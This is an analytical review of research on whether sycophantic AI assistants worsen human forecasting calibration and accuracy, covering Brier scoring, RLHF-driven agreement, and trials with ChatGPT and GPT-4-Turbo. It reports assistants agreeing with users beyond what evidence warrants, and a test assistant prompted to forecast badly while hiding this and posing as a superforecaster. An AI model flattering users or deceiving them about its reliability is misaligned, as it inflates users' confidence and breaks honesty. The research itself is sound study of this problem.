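# Can agreeable AI assistants degrade human forecasting accuracy and calibration?

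## Calibration, scoring and what an agreeable assistant does

People who forecast elections, share prices or wars now often consult an assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, and these assistants tend to agree with their users. That agreement can make people more confident without making them more accurate, which worsens a forecaster's calibration. There is much less evidence that ordinary assistants make people less accurate than they would be alone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people talked to a measurably agreeable chatbot before some of their decisions. Their accuracy on tasks with a right answer rose slightly, and so did their confidence. There is little direct evidence on probability forecasts of real events.

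### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%), that an event will happen by some date. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because someone who gave 70% to an event that never happened may have judged the odds perfectly. Calibration is the match, over many forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The most common calibration error is overconfidence, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the forecaster's knowledge justifies.

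The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all events, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is certain and wrong every time. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some papers report the score multiplied by 100, including *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), where always answering 50% scores 25.

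Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance, and is right about that, can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60%. If she says 90%, she can expect 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 by which she exaggerated.

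The table shows an invented forecaster's answers to ten questions. Before consulting anyone, she gives initial forecasts of 60% for five events and 20% for the other five. She then discusses each one with an assistant that supports whichever way she is leaning, and her final forecasts are 90% for the first five and 10% for the others.

| Event | Happened? | Initial forecast | Squared error | Final forecast | Squared error |
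|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| D | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| E | No | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| F | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 10% | 0.81 |
| G | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| H | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| I | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| J | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
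| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.20 | | 0.25 |

Her score got worse, and a split that Allan Murphy published in 1973 locates the damage:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is based on groups of forecasts that share a stated probability. It is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution measures how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the share that happened times the share that did not, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen.

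In the table, four events in ten happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Three of the first five happened and one of the last five, so each group's share is 0.2 away from the overall share and resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The initial forecasts of 60% and 20% match the group shares exactly, so calibration error is zero and the score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. After the conversation, the groups contain the same events, so resolution and uncertainty don't change. Calibration error rises to 0.05, the average of 0.3² and 0.1², which alone worsens the score from 0.20 to 0.25. She would have got the same score by answering 50% every time, even though she knows something about these events.

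(Ten forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to judge a real person. Estimating one individual's miscalibration often takes 100 or more, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026).)

### Accuracy without calibration, and calibration without accuracy

People also use "accuracy" in a cruder sense. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting by language models, defines it as the share of events for which the forecast fell on the correct side of a threshold such as 50%. By that measure, the forecaster in the table got seven out of ten both before and after her conversation, even though she had become badly calibrated.

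Conversely, someone who knew only that about four in ten such events happen could answer 40% every time and be perfectly calibrated. Her resolution would be zero, because she never distinguishes one event from another. She would be on the correct side of 50% six times out of ten, one fewer than the overconfident forecaster, but her Brier score would be slightly better (0.24 versus 0.25, where lower is better).

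Accuracy and calibration can also change separately in real people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their probability estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Some of them then practised with a neural network that was 94% accurate but gave probabilities closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted. When this group was later tested without the network, its calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041. Its yes-or-no accuracy had risen by about four percentage points, roughly the same gain as in the groups that saw the network's answers stated more confidently. The participants judged medical images rather than future events, but a forecasting study that reports only accuracy could miss a similar improvement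 or decline in calibration.

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next month's share price. Accuracy is then usually measured by absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecast of $150 for a share that ends at $170 has an absolute error of $20. Checking calibration requires a range. The forecaster might give a 90% interval of $140 to $160, meaning a 90% chance that the price will fall within it. Interval coverage is the proportion of such ranges that contain the outcome. If someone's 90% intervals contain it only half the time, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident, as is someone who assigns 90% to an event with a 60% chance of happening. Coverage needs to be considered together with width, because a range from zero to a million dollars will nearly always contain the outcome.

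### Three ways an assistant can do harm

Suppose three people ask an assistant about the same election, and their initial forecasts that the incumbent will win are 30%, 50% and 80%.

If the assistant gives everyone the same bad advice, say 90%, their forecasts all err in the same direction, and averaging them will not remove the shared error. If each person's error has a shared part with variance s² and a private part with variance v², the average of N forecasts has an expected squared error of s² + v²/N, so a bigger crowd shrinks only the private part. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested for this loss of diversity in a trial where one group received a deliberately biased assistant. The bias was the same for every user, regardless of what the user already thought.

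Or the assistant might invite deference, meaning that people adopt its answer with little reasoning of their own. Suppose its blind forecast, the one it gives without knowing the user's view, is 60%, and all three people write down 60%. Whether this hurts their scores depends on how good the assistant's forecast is. Deferring to a better forecaster improves people's scores, even if it doesn't improve their judgement. Schoenegger and colleagues suspected that people would be more likely to defer on especially difficult questions.

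Sycophancy differs from both because the assistant moves its answer towards what each user believes or wants to hear. The person at 30% gets reasons why the incumbent will lose and ends at 20%. The person at 80% gets reasons why the incumbent will win and ends at 90%. The assistant confirms the third person's view, at 50%, that the race is a toss-up. The average forecast is 53% both before and after, so it doesn't reveal that two of the three people have become more extreme without any new information.

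Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, contrast sycophancy with hallucination, in which a model introduces falsehoods. A sycophantic reply may contain no false statements, but it selects information that fits the user's hypothesis. A user who treats that information as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

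Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reserve the word sycophancy for inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. Inappropriate agreement is harder to identify in forecasting, because nobody knows at the time whether the user's 80% is a mistake, and the user may have real information. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the models of that time predicted the outcomes of conversations less accurately when users suggested wrong answers and more accurately when users suggested right ones. An assistant that ignored its user would avoid the harm from wrong suggestions but lose the benefit of right ones, so agreement is a fault only when the assistant moves further toward the user's view than the user's information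 warrants.

Many commonly cited studies of AI and judgement test shared bad advice or deference. Their results matter to forecasters, but they don't show whether an assistant's agreement is harmful.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model or preference model, learns to predict those choices, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this training makes the assistant more likely to agree with its users.

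The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied assistants that have long been superseded. The study used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 favoured a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually favoured a correction that explained the mistake over the endorsement. The results were also mixed on the effects of training. Selecting more strongly for answers the preference model rated highly reduced some forms of sycophancy, and some sycophancy was present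 before reinforcement learning began.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account that helps to explain the mixed results. Under light training pressure, the change in how often a model agrees with a false belief is roughly the strength of that pressure times the covariance, across the model's original answers, between agreeing and earning reward. Agreement therefore grows on prompts where agreeing answers already score better on average, and shrinks where corrections do. It changes very little if the original model nearly always corrected the user. In the paper's tests, publicly available reward models scored sample answers that agreed with the false belief above those that corrected it on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

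It is now less certain that human raters strongly favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large sets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival only slightly more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often widest when the user was right. They traced part of the inappropriate agreement to the grading instructions given to automated judges during training and to the user profiles given to deployed assistants. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

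Still, rewarding user approval can make a real product more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after release, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of those changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

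This kind of training is poorly suited to forecasts because raters judge an answer within minutes, while the event may be a year away. They can reward a forecast for sounding sensible or for pleasing them, but they can't yet reward it for being accurate.

### Alone, or with an independent assistant

Whether an agreeable assistant degrades a forecaster's accuracy depends on the alternative. Comparing her forecasts with the agreeable assistant to those she makes alone shows whether she would do better without it. Comparing them to those she makes with an independent assistant, which doesn't shift its forecast toward hers, shows the effect of the agreeableness. The assistant can help her even though its agreeableness harms her accuracy. If she scores 0.20 alone, 0.18 with an agreeable assistant and 0.15 with an independent one, where lower is better, the agreeable assistant has improved her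 score by 0.02, but its agreeableness has made her score 0.03 worse than it could have been.

Experiments often supply only one of these comparisons. Cheng et al. (2026) found that sycophantic AI increased people's conviction that they were right in real interpersonal conflicts. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the comparison was with an AI designed to resist sycophancy, so the result doesn't show how using AI compares with not using it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with no chat, with an ordinary chatbot and with a more sycophantic one, but did not include an independent assistant. Batista and Griffiths compared an unmodified chatbot with one that gave examples chosen without regard to the user's guess, but had no group working without AI. In the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, the control group used a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions, so it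 neither worked alone nor had an independent adviser of equal ability.

"The same person" is also an idealisation, since nobody can answer the same question for the first time twice. Experimenters instead assign people to conditions at random, or have each person answer different questions under each condition. Comparing initial with final forecasts is easier but less reliable, because people also revise their forecasts when they just think again. The change after a conversation must therefore be compared with the change in people who spent the same time reconsidering alone.

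## A trial of 991 forecasters with a good and a deliberately biased assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant and asked them to forecast six quantities, including a stock index and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea the following month. Some people got an assistant instructed to forecast well, and others got one instructed to forecast badly and hide it. Both groups made smaller errors on average than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts, and the people with the bad assistant did about as well as those with the good one.

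The trial doesn't show that agreeable assistants are harmless, even if people can benefit from an assistant designed to mislead them. The near-tie between the two assistants depends on a single question about bitcoin, and the biased assistant's instructions were close to the opposite of sycophantic.

### Three groups and two prompts

The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Everyone received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate forecasters won another $100. Paying only the top forecaster would have encouraged extreme guesses, which are usually less accurate but improve the chance of finishing first. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or never used their assistant.

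The researchers randomly assigned people to the three groups, with one and a half times as many in the group with the good assistant as in each of the others. Both the good and the bad assistant ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Its training data ended in April 2023 and it had no internet access, so it couldn't look up recent figures. Participants used the assistant through a page that looked like ChatGPT. They had to send at least one message and could send up to 25, though they weren't told about the upper limit.

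The good assistant was prompted to act as a superforecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, uses this term for people whose records are among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. The assistant was to start from the base rate (how often similar things had happened before), adjust for the case at hand, give arguments on both sides, and offer a range as well as a best estimate. Its prompt also included ten rules from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner.

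The other prompt described a biased forecaster with "a track record of terrible predictions". It told the model to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, make forecasts far from any historical trend, present only the evidence for its position, admit no uncertainty and include a number in every answer. The model was also told to conceal all this and persuade people that it was a superforecaster. The first version of the paper called this assistant "biased" and later versions call it "noisy". "Biased" fits better because the assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions, whereas noise would produce errors in both directions.

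The control group's assistant ran on DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model, and was told not to provide forecasts. The researchers gave this group an assistant because people without one might have rushed through the questions, which would have made the other two assistants look better than they were.

### How the researchers measured error

Participants answered each question with a single number. The researchers scored it by absolute error once the true value became known, about five weeks later. Before starting, everyone read an explanation of this measure and had to pass a one-question quiz on it.

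Since people could type anything, some of the answers were absurd. The researchers first trimmed the top and bottom 5% of errors on each question. They had planned in advance to do this only for the control group, but they extended it to all three groups because outliers had left the groups' averages differing by a factor of up to 1,000 on some questions. They then divided the errors by the control group's standard deviation (a measure of spread), which puts dollars, flights and migrants on a common scale. Finally, they capped the errors at three standard deviations. An error score of 0.5 means an error half the size of the control group's standard deviation on that question, and lower is better.

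The researchers also asked each assistant the bare questions, with no human involved. The table shows how far those answers were from the truth, followed by the mean error of the people in each group.

| Quantity, for December 2023 | Good assistant's own answer | Noisy assistant's own answer | Control group's error | Good assistant's users | Noisy assistant's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
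| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers on a preprint site | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
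| Mean of all six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean without bitcoin | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The noisy assistant's own answers were worse than the good assistant's on every question, though only slightly on bitcoin. But its users beat the good assistant's users on three questions and did worse on the other three. On the rouble question, they did worse than the control group.

Averaged over all six questions, the good assistant's users had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and the noisy assistant's users had errors 28% smaller. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce among this many people. The noisy assistant's users had errors 0.04 smaller than the good assistant's users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 smaller to 0.03 larger. So the good assistant is unlikely to have been much better on these six questions taken together.

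These results may not generalize beyond the questions tested. The trial had nearly a thousand participants but only six questions. Its confidence intervals allow for the chance of having recruited different people, but not for the chance of having picked different questions.

### The bitcoin question

Bitcoin's hash rate is much less well known than its price. It measures how many guesses per second the computers on the bitcoin network make as they compete to add the next block of transactions. Forecasters had to give the figure in terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second, which at the time was in the hundreds of millions. A single bitcoin cost tens of thousands of dollars, so anyone who entered the price by mistake gave an answer thousands of times too low.

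Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people did this. The noisy assistant's users gave a median forecast five orders of magnitude higher than other participants did, and were at most half as likely to enter a number that could have been a bitcoin price. The noisy assistant tended to give high numbers, and most people's forecasts on this question were far too low.

It is less clear why the good assistant didn't help. Its answer was only 49% too low, so anyone who copied it would have done comparatively well. Evidently most of its users didn't copy it, or they got a different answer when they asked. The authors say they are unsure of the mechanism.

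Without bitcoin, users of the good assistant forecast more accurately than users of the noisy one, as the researchers had predicted. Their mean error was 0.40, against 0.47 for the noisy assistant's users and 0.67 for the control group. The difference between the two assistants, calculated before rounding, was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). But the researchers chose to leave bitcoin out after seeing the data, and they say this conclusion needs replication.

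Answers to a question that people have misread reveal little about their forecasting, which is a reason to exclude this one. But people also misread questions outside experiments, and an assistant that prevents a huge misunderstanding is useful, even if by accident, so there is also a case for keeping it. The choice affects the ranking of the two assistants, but both groups had smaller average errors than the control group either way.

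### Fewer blunders, but a worse crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues had expected both assistants to make the crowd less accurate by pushing everyone towards the same answer. To test this, they took the median for each question in each group and averaged the results.

| Average of the medians | Control | Good assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

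The noisy assistant's crowd was the most accurate of the three with the bitcoin question included and the least accurate without it, when its error was nearly twice the control group's. The 95% intervals without bitcoin are far apart (0.27 to 0.31 for the noisy assistant, 0.12 to 0.18 for the control group). The two rows also imply that the median score on the bitcoin question was about 2.6 in the control group and among the good assistant's users, and about 1.1 among the noisy assistant's users. These scores are large enough for that one question to outweigh the other five.

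It is not entirely clear what these medians measure. The paper refers to median forecasts, but describes taking the median of each "dependent variable", which in this trial is the error score. The two can be very different. If the true value is 100, and half the forecasters say 90 and half say 110, the median forecast is right but the median error is 10. If the figures are median errors, they describe a typical forecaster rather than the crowd's combined forecast.

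Leaving out bitcoin, the noisy assistant lowered the mean error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the average of the medians from 0.15 to 0.28, probably because a few enormous errors can dominate a mean but have little effect on a median. In the control group, for example, the mean error on the flights question was 0.39 and the standard deviation was 1.00. Errors can't be negative, so a spread that wide means that most people were fairly close and a minority were wildly wrong. Among the noisy assistant's users, the mean was 0.03 and the standard deviation was 0.10, so almost nobody was wildly wrong. The paper's appendix similarly attributes most of the noisy group's advantage to its having fewer forecasts at the trimming limit.

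So the noisy assistant seems to have helped some people avoid absurd answers while making others' decent answers worse. An estimate of daily commercial flights that is 46% too high is very helpful to someone who has no idea of the number, but not to someone who would have been within 10% on their own. Because the assistant was biased in the same direction for everybody, averaging more people's forecasts would not have removed the error.

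The authors conclude that the effect on crowd forecasts is unclear, and they reject the worry that assistants consistently degrade them. That is a fair reading of two analyses that point in opposite directions. However, they consider it plausible to exclude the bitcoin question when comparing the two assistants' effects on individuals. If that is justified, the question should be excluded from the crowd analysis too. With it excluded, the biased assistant made crowd forecasts worse.

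In practice, forecasters don't all use the same assistant, but different assistants may still lead them to similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Spiro also checked whether the models' biases had spread to people on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning more about the outcomes over time. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than these models, so they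 had less reason than most people to follow them.

Some later accounts of the trial leave out these complications. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites it as evidence that language models improve "human superforecasting accuracy" by 23% without reducing the diversity of forecasts. The participants were members of the public, not superforecasters. The 23% comes from the first version of the trial's paper, whose figures were later revised, and that version's abstract already mentioned the question with the outsized effect.

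### Skill and difficulty

The researchers also expected weaker forecasters to gain more, as weaker workers had in several earlier studies of AI in consulting, customer support and programming. To measure skill, they asked everyone beforehand for the probabilities of three events by the end of 2023: that US petrol would pass $4 a gallon, that an earthquake of at least magnitude 5 would happen somewhere, and that Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the House of Representatives. Participants also guessed the average probability others would give. The researchers ranked people on both tasks and counted the top half as higher-skilled.

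The two halves gained almost exactly the same amount from each assistant, but three questions are a very weak test of skill. In the control group, the supposedly better forecasters had errors only 0.06 lower on the main questions, which could easily be chance. (The first version of the paper reported a statistically significant gap of 0.10, but the revised version did not.) Because the test barely separates good forecasters from bad ones, it can't show much about which of them an assistant helps. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that it could not identify consistently excellent forecasters.

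The test of question difficulty has a similar problem. A tenth of the control group rated how hard each question was, and they rated the migrant and bitcoin questions hardest. Across all six questions, difficulty made no significant difference to how much the assistants helped. When the bitcoin question was excluded, the noisy assistant was significantly less helpful on hard questions, but the only hard question left was the migrant one, where the assistant's own answer was almost six times the true number. One question is too little evidence to show whether people rely on an assistant more when a question is hard.

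### Did the conversation help, or the numbers?

The noisy assistant was a worse forecaster, yet its users improved about as much. Schoenegger and colleagues infer that the quality of the assistants' predictions can't fully explain the gain. They suggest that the conversation itself may have been a main factor, because discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model gets people to think harder about the question.

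This is possible, but the argument depends on the near-tie between the assistants, which disappears without the bitcoin question. A simpler explanation is that both assistants gave people a number of roughly the right size. Even the noisy assistant's answers were within a factor of two of the truth on four questions and within a factor of six on the other two. Someone guessing an unfamiliar quantity can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the control group's assistant had instructions not to offer a number that might correct them. Discussion of uncertainty is especially unlikely to explain the noisy group's gain, because that group's assistant had instructions not to acknowledge any.

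Separating these explanations would take at least two more groups, one that sees GPT-4-Turbo's number without any conversation and one that talks to a GPT-4-Turbo barred from giving numbers. The control group's assistant was less capable and also gave no forecasts, so either difference could account for the result. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the trial doesn't isolate the mechanism.

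According to the first version of the paper, the chat logs show that people both asked the assistant for forecasts and discussed them with it at length. But the researchers didn't record people's own forecasts on the main questions before the conversation, so we can't calculate how far each person moved. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that did record initial and final forecasts. Seeing a single recommendation was enough to move people, on average, between 55% and 65% of the way towards it, whether it came from an AI or a human expert, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average.

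It is also uncertain how much the superforecasting prompt contributed. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested dozens of prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions. Compared with just asking for a probability, a short instruction to act as a superforecaster improved the models' average Brier score by 0.001, and a longer one improved it by 0.002. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. These were newer models answering a different kind of question, but the result suggests that the good assistant may have been little better than ordinary GPT-4-Turbo, in which case the trial compared an ordinary assistant with a deliberately biased one.

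### A stubborn assistant rather than an agreeable one

No assistant in the trial was designed to agree with its user. The noisy prompt told the model to form its own extreme view and reject any evidence against it, so the assistant should have pushed back when a user proposed a sensible number.

On the bitcoin question, the noisy assistant's high numbers probably led some people who had confused the hash rate with the price to correct their forecasts. An agreeable assistant that accepted the user's figure would have left the mistake in place and made the user more confident in it. The trial's most surprising result may therefore be partly due to the assistant's disagreement with users.

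GPT-4-Turbo may have had sycophantic tendencies, and participants could tell it their forecasts and ask for feedback. But both main groups used the same model, so comparing them doesn't show how those tendencies affected the forecasts.

The trial also didn't test whether either group did better than it would have with no assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues accept that assistants could make people less accurate than they would be alone, but think this unlikely. The 24% and 28% improvements are relative to a control group that had to open a chat with a model that wouldn't forecast. That chat might have prompted some useful thought or merely wasted people's time. The improvements are also specific to a model that is now far out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that have reached the level of the best human forecasters, and forecasts from one of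 those would presumably help people more. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the trial with either old or new models.

The trial's largest gap is calibration. The main questions asked for a single number without a range, so the answers can't show whether people became overconfident. Participants gave probabilities only for the three skill questions, before the main task began. If the main task had also asked for ranges or probabilities, the trial would have been a good test of whether an assistant that expresses no uncertainty makes people more confident.

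Even with ranges, the result would have been hard to interpret. The noisy prompt made the assistant's forecasts worse and also made it sound more certain, and either change could have distorted people's confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* avoids this problem by varying only the certainty of the AI's answers. A forecasting trial could do the same by giving two groups the same estimates, with a wide range for one group and a narrow range for the other, and asking all participants for their own 90% intervals.

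## Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price with ChatGPT or with colleagues

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, recorded people's forecasts before they consulted anyone, which Schoenegger and colleagues did not. About 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price one month ahead, consulted either ChatGPT or a few colleagues, and then predicted it again. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs and became more accurate.

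Bleizeffer (2026), in *2026 Best 40-Under-40 Business Professors*, credits Parra-Moyano's work with showing that uncritical reliance on generative AI can make decisions worse. The experiment is good evidence that people forecast differently after consulting ChatGPT than after consulting colleagues. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker because everyone forecast the price of the same share, and the ChatGPT users would have been more accurate if that price had risen enough. The experiment also doesn't show that ChatGPT agreed with its users.

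### Two forecasts and a consultation

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price, which had risen sharply, and each wrote down a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share with colleagues in small groups, without AI, or to ask ChatGPT about it without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

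| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with the initial forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts that included decimals | More common | Less common |

The two groups started with similar forecasts, but the ChatGPT users' final forecasts were about $7 higher. This difference doesn't depend on what later happened to the price, and random assignment makes it unlikely that it came from differences between the people in each group.

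It is harder to say how much of the difference came from ChatGPT, because no participants reconsidered their forecasts without either ChatGPT or colleagues. If people would have raised their forecasts by $5 anyway after looking at the rising chart again, ChatGPT had almost no effect and the colleagues had a large one. The discussions also provide less evidence than the number of participants suggests, because people in the same group influence each other. For example, 150 people talking in groups of five provide only 30 independent conversations.

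### A single price decides who was accurate

Çelebi reports whether each group became more or less accurate, but not the size of the errors or Nvidia's final price. Judging by those changes in accuracy, the price probably ended below what most of the executives first predicted. Someone who raises a forecast by $5.11 becomes less accurate if the price ends less than $2.56 (half the increase) above the original forecast. Someone who lowers the same forecast by $2.20 becomes more accurate only if the price ends more than $1.10 below it.

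The table shows what would have happened at other prices, using an invented initial forecast of $130.

| Price after a month | Error of initial forecast ($130) | Error after ChatGPT ($135.11) | Error after colleagues ($127.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $130 | $0.00 | $5.11 | $2.20 |
| $140 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

At $120, the results match those of the experiment. At $140, the same executives having the same conversations would have produced the opposite headline.

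A larger sample would not have solved this problem. The improvement among people who talked to colleagues was statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for chance differences in who was recruited, as in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues. That trial at least had six questions, whereas the Nvidia experiment had one.

News can easily outweigh a shift of $5.11, which is about 4% of the price of a $130 share. Fortune reported that in June 2024 Nvidia lost more than $500 billion of its value in three days, falling below $3 trillion. A conversation with ChatGPT or a colleague is unlikely to have much bearing on whether such a fall happens in a given month.

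If Nvidia's price is as likely to end well above the forecasts as well below them, a group that raises its forecasts for no good reason will still beat a group that lowers them about half the time. So the accuracy result is roughly what a coin toss could have produced. If the ChatGPT users had lost in ten separate months, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce ten straight losses only about once in a thousand attempts. Results for ten technology shares in the same month would be less informative, because their prices tend to move together. Çelebi describes a single one-month wait. Even if the researchers held sessions at different times, they would have had only a few outcomes, all for Nvidia.

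Comparing the executives' forecasts with Nvidia's share price on the day they made them would be more informative than checking them against the price a month later, which depends partly on luck. A share's current price already reflects most of what investors know, so a sensible forecast for next month is usually close to it, with perhaps 1% added for average growth. If the initial forecasts were already well above the current price, adding another $5 was a mistake even if the price then soared. If the initial forecasts were below it, the ChatGPT users may have been right to raise them.

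### Decimals as a sign of overconfidence

The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because someone who predicts $137.45 claims to know more than someone who predicts $140. Executives who used ChatGPT became significantly more likely to give such forecasts, while those who talked to colleagues became less likely to.

But people might write decimals after using ChatGPT for other reasons. They may have copied a figure from its answer, or added 5% to the current price on the chart. Groups trying to agree on a number will often settle on a round one. Neither habit shows how sure anyone is. Someone who wrote $137.45 might still put a 90% interval of $90 to $185 around it.

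Asking the executives for a range would have been a better way to measure their confidence. *The decrease in confidence with forecast extremity*, a study of chief financial officers, measured confidence partly by the width of forecast ranges. Officers whose forecasts were more extreme gave wider ranges and were less sure they were right, though the optimists still expected less than half the volatility implied by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. So people who become more optimistic don't necessarily become more confident, and the Nvidia experiment needed to measure the two separately.

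Even if the executives had given ranges, we could have learned little about their calibration from one share price. If 300 people give similar 90% intervals, the price will fall inside nearly all of them or outside nearly all of them, and neither result would show how often their intervals contain the outcome in general. The increase in decimals suggests that ChatGPT made people more confident, but it can't show whether they became overconfident.

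### Why ChatGPT users went up

The researchers' main explanation is that ChatGPT extended Nvidia's past rise into the future. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found supporting evidence when they gave language models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. The models' forecasts continued recent trends, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk by Green, notes that the models largely show such biases despite their demonstrable knowledge of the research on them.

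However, people extrapolate trends too, as Chen and colleagues point out, and all the executives had looked at the rising chart before making their first forecasts. For this explanation to hold, ChatGPT would have had to extrapolate more strongly than they did. The experiment can't distinguish stronger extrapolation from general optimism about shares, because both raise forecasts when a share has been rising. Testing a falling share would separate them, since extrapolation would lower forecasts and optimism would raise them.

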